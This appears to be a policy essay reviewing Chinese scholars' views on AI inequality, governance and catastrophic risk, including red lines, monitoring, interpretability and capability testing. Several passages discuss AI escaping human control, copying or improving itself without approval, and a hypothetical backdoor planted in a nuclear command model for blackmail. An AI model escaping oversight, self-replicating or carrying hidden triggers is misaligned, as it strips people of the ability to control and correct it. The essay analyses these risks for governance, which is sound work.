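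Qi Dapeng challenges the prediction more directly, though he may not have had Feng in mind. He claims that cheap open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, spread power. People can download an open model and run it on their own machines. This is a serious problem for Feng. His best answer is that a state also needs chips and electricity to run the model for millions of people, as well as staff to adapt it, and that it still relies on others for the next version.

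How much the last point matters depends on the task. Suppose the best models double in ability every year, by some measure, and open models are always a year behind. The leader goes from 2 to 4 to 8, while a country using open models goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The ratio stays at two to one, but the difference grows from 1 to 2 to 4. Last year's model may be good enough to diagnose common illnesses, so the gap hardly matters there. But being a year behind could be decisive every year when a country is trying to break into an opponent's computers or defend its own. Open models can therefore reduce inequality in living standards much more than military inequality.

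Another reason to doubt a lasting gap, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that AI has both civilian and military uses and spreads easily, so an expensive technological lead probably won't last long. They also report that armed forces can be slow to use the AI they have. In one American account, applying to deploy a system took two weeks, sharing the data needed for approval took six months, and getting other departments to accept it took another six to twelve months. Feng tended to treat having AI as the same as being able to use it, which overstates the advantage of rich states with slow bureaucracies.

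Two other objections concern how good AI is at strategy. Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun object to the whole discipline's habit of modelling political actors as purely rational. Feng's argument can still hold, because a state doesn't need a perfect model of its opponent to gain an advantage, only a better one than the opponent has. Feng also concedes much of their point with his idea of hybrid diplomacy.

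Yang Weiren reports the other objection, by Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who argue that command in war requires abduction (finding the most plausible explanation for incomplete evidence), while existing AI works by induction from past data. They think more data or computing power won't fix this. If they are right, the "transparent" confrontation Feng described between a state with AI and one without it won't happen. But their objection is stronger against programs trained on closed games than against today's general models, which can suggest and compare explanations for an unfamiliar situation, though it is unclear whether they do this well enough to be trusted in a war.

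### How far the monopoly has come about

Feng's prediction of an early monopoly was broadly right about the production of AI. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) finds that a few states and companies increasingly control advanced chips, large data centres and the energy they need. He argues that AI inequality is now less about who can use the technology than about who can produce it.

"Monopoly" is still too strong a word. Yang Weiren places the United States and China in the lead, with the European Union, Japan, India, Russia, Israel, Singapore and South Korea close behind. Several of these are small, but most are rich, so they are better evidence against a monopoly than against inequality.

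The use of AI has spread much further than its production. Zhu and colleagues recount how Azerbaijan, which is not a great power, used a fleet of drones to gain the upper hand over Armenia in 2020. Not all of the drones were highly autonomous, so the case is only a rough test of Feng's claims about AI. Still, it shows that a smaller state can buy an advantage, and it fits Ereli's distinction because most of the drones were foreign models. Such a buyer can beat a neighbour, but its suppliers can refuse to sell it spare parts or the next model.

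Feng's expectations about companies have also held up fairly well. In the Fudan serial, Li Yan writes that some technology companies now have power in areas of governance that used to belong only to states. He also describes the technical community as rising above national interests, much as Feng imagined leading scientists would. The earlier doubt about the scientists' independence applies to Li's claim too.

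Feng's most important prediction is that the gap will become too wide to close, and eight years is too short to test it. Production has stayed concentrated even as AI has moved beyond the narrow systems he had in mind, which gives his prediction some support. Followers falling further behind each year despite open models and heavy spending would be evidence of a permanent gap. If they stay a constant distance behind, the world will be unequal in roughly the way Feng described, but a country that finds the money and the chips could still catch up.

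## Policy reports and public statements: how Chinese scholars treat catastrophic and loss-of-control risk

The Chinese scholars discussed here mostly worry about people misusing AI, or AI turning a military crisis into a war. Fewer write at length about AI escaping human control, though one wants countries to suspend research on any system that crosses certain limits.

### Alignment and suspicion at SIIS

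In 2023, Lu and colleagues, including Feng, called value alignment one of the major challenges for AI safety. Value alignment means getting AI to act in line with human goals and ethical norms, and they wanted it to cover every stage from design to use. They also quoted a 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in which hundreds of researchers and executives called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Lu and colleagues didn't explain how AI might cause extinction or say whether they agreed with the statement.

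Their three technical principles are more concrete. The first is "scalable supervision". In alignment research, a similar term usually means overseeing systems whose work people can't fully check. Lu and colleagues use theirs more broadly, for supervising how people develop, use and update AI so that nobody uses it to endanger others. This is mainly a defence against misuse. The other two are interpretability, which helps people understand how a system reaches its decisions, and tests for hazardous capabilities. Both would help against escape as well as misuse. For example, developers need to know if a model can break into computers, whether the attacker might be a criminal using the model or the model itself.

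In their report, Lu and colleagues favour the United Nations for making international rules. They thought an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN Secretary-General had just backed, might become the basic structure for future rules. They expected China to help negotiate a binding ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In June of that year, however, Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China wrote in *Global AI Innovative Governance* that countries were still deeply divided over whether to sign a treaty at all. Lu and colleagues also recommend talks on AI "safety and stability" with the United States, Britain and other technology powers, partly to prevent miscalculation. They add that domestic rules should not hold back technological progress.

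Lu and colleagues were much more suspicious of Britain's planned AI safety summit. They cited Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's hope for joint British and American leadership in future technology, and what they saw as a British attempt to set up an international AI regulator in London. They may well have been right about the ambition, but a host that wants influence can still be right about the danger, and a test for hazardous capabilities works the same way whoever proposes it. China seems to have accepted at least part of this argument, since Fu Ying notes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that it signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration.

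Lu Chuanying discusses escape more directly in *人工智能:一项战略性技术的应用及治理* ("AI: the application and governance of a strategic technology"), written at SIIS in late 2023 or later. If AI surpasses people in cognitive ability and becomes conscious of making its own decisions, he writes, people may lose control of it, and it might harm or even destroy those who try to control it. He thinks this fear comes partly from science fiction and partly from "technology panic" over systems that are hard to understand. He also objects that such fears are static because they ignore how quickly governance is developing. So he opposes halting AI development and wants more research on interpretability and closer monitoring of AI systems' behavior.

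His point about science fiction is weak, since a danger can appear in novels and still be real. AI could also escape control without being conscious if it pursued a goal and got around the people trying to stop it. His point about governance is stronger, but it holds only if governance keeps up with AI. Li Yan thinks it doesn't, because AI changes within months, weeks or even days, while international negotiations take years.

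At the Shanghai Forum in April 2026, Feng said that fast technical change, growing military threats and great-power competition were disrupting AI governance. His military examples included drone swarms and robotic dogs already tested in combat. He also said that China and the United States were forming parallel technology ecosystems, and that Chinese, American and European governance was not converging. The published summary describes no scenario in which AI escapes control.

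This is only weak evidence that he dismisses the possibility, because the summary is one paragraph long and the session was about the AI divide. Another speaker, Mo Shengkai, did call value alignment crucial to global order, according to CGAIG's *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum on "Global AI Governance"* (2026). Feng recommended there, rather generally, that all countries participate more and balance development with governance.

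### Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the safety association

Much of Fu's essay is a review of *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. The main danger she takes from it is military escalation. AI could make it harder for adversaries to predict each other's intentions, and its reasoning could become impossible to follow if it takes part in strategic decisions. AI would also be difficult to inspect, because programmers can write it on any networked computer, while physical weapons leave traces when a state makes or deploys them.

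Fu adds that AI has no emotional or moral capacity, which makes it dangerous to entrust with decisions about risk that involve human nature. She thinks AI can't turn against war the way people can after seeing the suffering it causes. In 2018 Feng treated this lack of feeling as an advantage. Fu also mentions the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI may one day influence or even control people, but she doesn't discuss it further.

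Fu wants China and the United States to cooperate. In October 2019 her centre, CISS, and the Brookings Institution began a joint project on AI weapons. The two institutions have discussed building international humanitarian law into such weapons and banning their use against nuclear power plants and large dams. Fu blames the American government for the lack of official cooperation. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, gives a more balanced account in the centre's report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"). The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng writes that it then stalled because of disagreements over technology policy, security and strategy, and because the American government changed.

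In *人工智能国际治理* (2024) ("International governance of AI"), Xue Lan and Zhao Jing examine how well institutions cope as national problems spill over into global ones and old and new ways of governing interfere with each other. They favour "agile" governance, which means classifying risks and adjusting the rules quickly as the technology changes. Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao apply the idea to regulators in *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (2024) ("Agile AI governance in practice"), which matches types of risk with sets of policy tools.

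Xue is more concerned about catastrophe than these two articles might suggest. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and others warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. This is compatible with agile governance if the strict rules apply only to the few most capable systems.

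Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other countries had set up. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Network", which puts development first. Fu describes it as a way for China to foster international exchange and mentions no role of her own in it. Her and Xue's contributions to international dialogue are clearer in the project with Brookings and the paper with Bengio. A Chinese programme for international dialogue on frontier technology helped fund Xue and Zhao's article.

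Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, consider the association's founding a pivotal moment for the governance of the most advanced AI in China, but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home and growing geopolitical tension. A later commentary, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, similarly describes a body that has leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

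Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes in the centre's 2026 report that governments have moved from "AI safety" towards "AI security". Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. She thinks this shift weakens cooperation, because AI gets drawn into geopolitical rivalry once governments discuss it mainly as a matter of national security.

### The argument over nuclear weapons

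Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025), they argue against Bengio, who wants nuclear-style controls on the most advanced AI, and against the UN Secretary-General's proposal for an AI agency like the IAEA. Lu and colleagues had been open to that proposal.

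Su and Jia give three main reasons. First, AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology because it depends on open-source software and has a huge range of uses. Second, its risks are less certain. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but not where it is, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the dangers of AI will be. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance" (共同无知). Third, countries already govern AI through many different institutions, and a single central authority would fit badly with them.

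Su and Jia fear that the wrong controls would slow useful innovation and widen the AI divide. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons could even cause an arms race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries that had not yet tested a bomb, so a government that expects a similar treaty for AI has a reason to develop the technology quickly before the treaty takes effect. Su and Jia prefer comparisons with electricity, the internet or food safety, and don't want talk of superintelligence or doomsday to draw attention away from present problems.

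They cite Feng, Xue Shikun and Ma for the view that AI needs strict, nuclear-style control. This is one of the few places where another scholar connects Feng with severe risk, but the view may not be his own, because the cited article compares the approaches of different governments, including the European Union's, which puts regulation first.

Su and Jia are right that the IAEA's methods wouldn't transfer easily. But this is little evidence of how much harm AI could do, and "common ignorance" can just as well be a reason for more caution. They also underestimate one similarity, which is that training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and these are easier to track than software. But Su and Jia's argument becomes very strong once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. The best time for strict control is therefore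 before release.

Qi Haotian instead judges whether rivals can handle a danger together by how high the risk is and how easy it is to recognise. When a risk is high and easy to recognise, he expects rivals to cooperate on prevention. His example is the November 2024 meeting in Lima, where the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When a risk is high but hard to recognise, as with autonomous weapons and AI cyberattacks, he expects a race. He uses "loss of control" to mean that such military systems could start or escalate a conflict.

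Qi doesn't apply the scheme to a general AI system that evades correction, but that risk would probably belong in the second group. If so, rivals would race where they most need to cooperate. He proposes making the risk easier to recognise. Tests for hazardous capabilities could therefore help diplomacy as well as engineering, if both sides believe the results.

### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

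CISS prepared its 2026 report after talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Its six chapters cover how terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors might use AI. Lu, who had moved to Tongji University by then, wrote one of them. He worries that such groups can use AI cheaply, hide their part in an attack and leave others to bear the damage. He also considers a group planting a hidden weakness in an AI model inside a nuclear command system, then using it for blackmail. He proposes a binding convention, partly inspired by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for checking open-source models.

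Xiao regards chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as unlikely but potentially extremely harmful. She cites a RAND study from December 2025 in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recreating a dangerous virus. Nobody carried out the steps, and she notes that a model can't do the laboratory work. She worries that it can bring together scattered knowledge that used to take years of training to acquire. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, finds that terrorists still use language models in scattered, experimental ways, mostly for propaganda, recruitment and planning.

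The report and Su and Jia disagree about whether to respond by restricting models. Sun suggests bringing highly capable models under multilateral export controls and having cloud companies check who trains large models on their computers. He admits that existing controls mostly serve technological competition, but thinks the American rules of January 2025 could also keep powerful models away from unidentified users. Su and Jia cite the same rules as an example of Cold War thinking. They argue that blockades push rivals to develop their own technology, and that DeepSeek's open models show how little a blockade can achieve.

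Xiao's proposal seems better than either position. She would judge models by their abilities instead of simply calling them open or closed. Developers could freely release ordinary programming help, but they would test a model for dangerous uses before release and restrict it if it could help someone make a biological weapon. This keeps most of the openness that Su and Jia value. It can still fail if one careless developer releases a dangerous model, so Xiao also wants international norms on which abilities need special care.

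In his own chapter, Qi argues that the worst risks come from combinations of factors. For example, an AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. He therefore wants China and the United States to begin with small, practical steps, such as basic safeguards on models that can produce chemical or biological information.

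### Li Yan's red lines

Among these authors, Li Yan makes the most demanding proposal. She writes about catastrophic and existential risks from the most advanced AI, and wants governments to stop relying on voluntary promises and set two kinds of limits.

A system would cross a red line if it could credibly cause mass casualties or the collapse of society, paralyze critical infrastructure, or threaten human existence. Its developers would have to suspend research and deployment immediately, and outsiders would check it. Yellow lines are for less certain cases, such as a model with unexpected abilities or a tendency to overstep its limits. These would lead to a full assessment, closer monitoring and restrictions on use.

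Li's list of prohibitions covers all three dangers. It would bar autonomous weapons from killing without human supervision. It would also bar people from using AI to design biological weapons or deceive the public on a large scale, and AI from carrying out large destructive cyberattacks on its own. Finally, AI would need human approval to copy itself, improve itself or gain wider access to computer systems. This last rule deals directly with escape, and it applies whether or not AI is conscious or hostile.

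Lu's objection to halting AI development doesn't really apply to Li, who would suspend a dangerous system and let the rest continue. Enforcement is the harder problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a "credible" route to disaster, and a government that is ahead in AI may not let foreigners inspect its best model. Li describes a world of deep distrust and mostly non-binding rules. Her advice to start with small technical projects, such as joint model testing, is more realistic than a mandatory suspension, but it might be too slow if she is right about how quickly AI changes.

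Other Chinese experts share Li's concern about loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examine the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. They find growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treat the framework as a guide to the thinking of technical experts and policy advisers, so scholars of international relations, who are used to studying wars and treaties, may understate how much people in China worry about losing control of AI.

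| Source | Main harm | How it could happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Misaligned or misused AI; conflict | Weak oversight; miscalculation between states | Technical tests, UN rules, bilateral talks |
| Lu, SIIS article | Escape, though partly "panic" | AI surpasses people and decides for itself | Continue development; improve monitoring |
| Feng, 2026 | Military threats | Faster weapons and great-power rivalry | Wider participation in governance |
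| Fu | Military escalation | Opaque decisions and misread intentions | US–China cooperation; limits on AI weapons |
| Xue and Zhao | Poorly coordinated governance | Old and new approaches clash | Agile, risk-based rules |
| Su and Jia | Panic and harmful controls | Misleading nuclear comparisons | Flexible governance by many institutions |
| Qi, 2025 | Military conflict | Weapons fail in ways that are hard to foresee | Make risks easier to recognise |
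| CISS report | Misuse by non-state actors | AI makes expert knowledge easier to use | Tests before release; international norms |
| Li Yan | Escape, autonomous weapons and misuse | Dangerous abilities without binding limits | Red and yellow lines |
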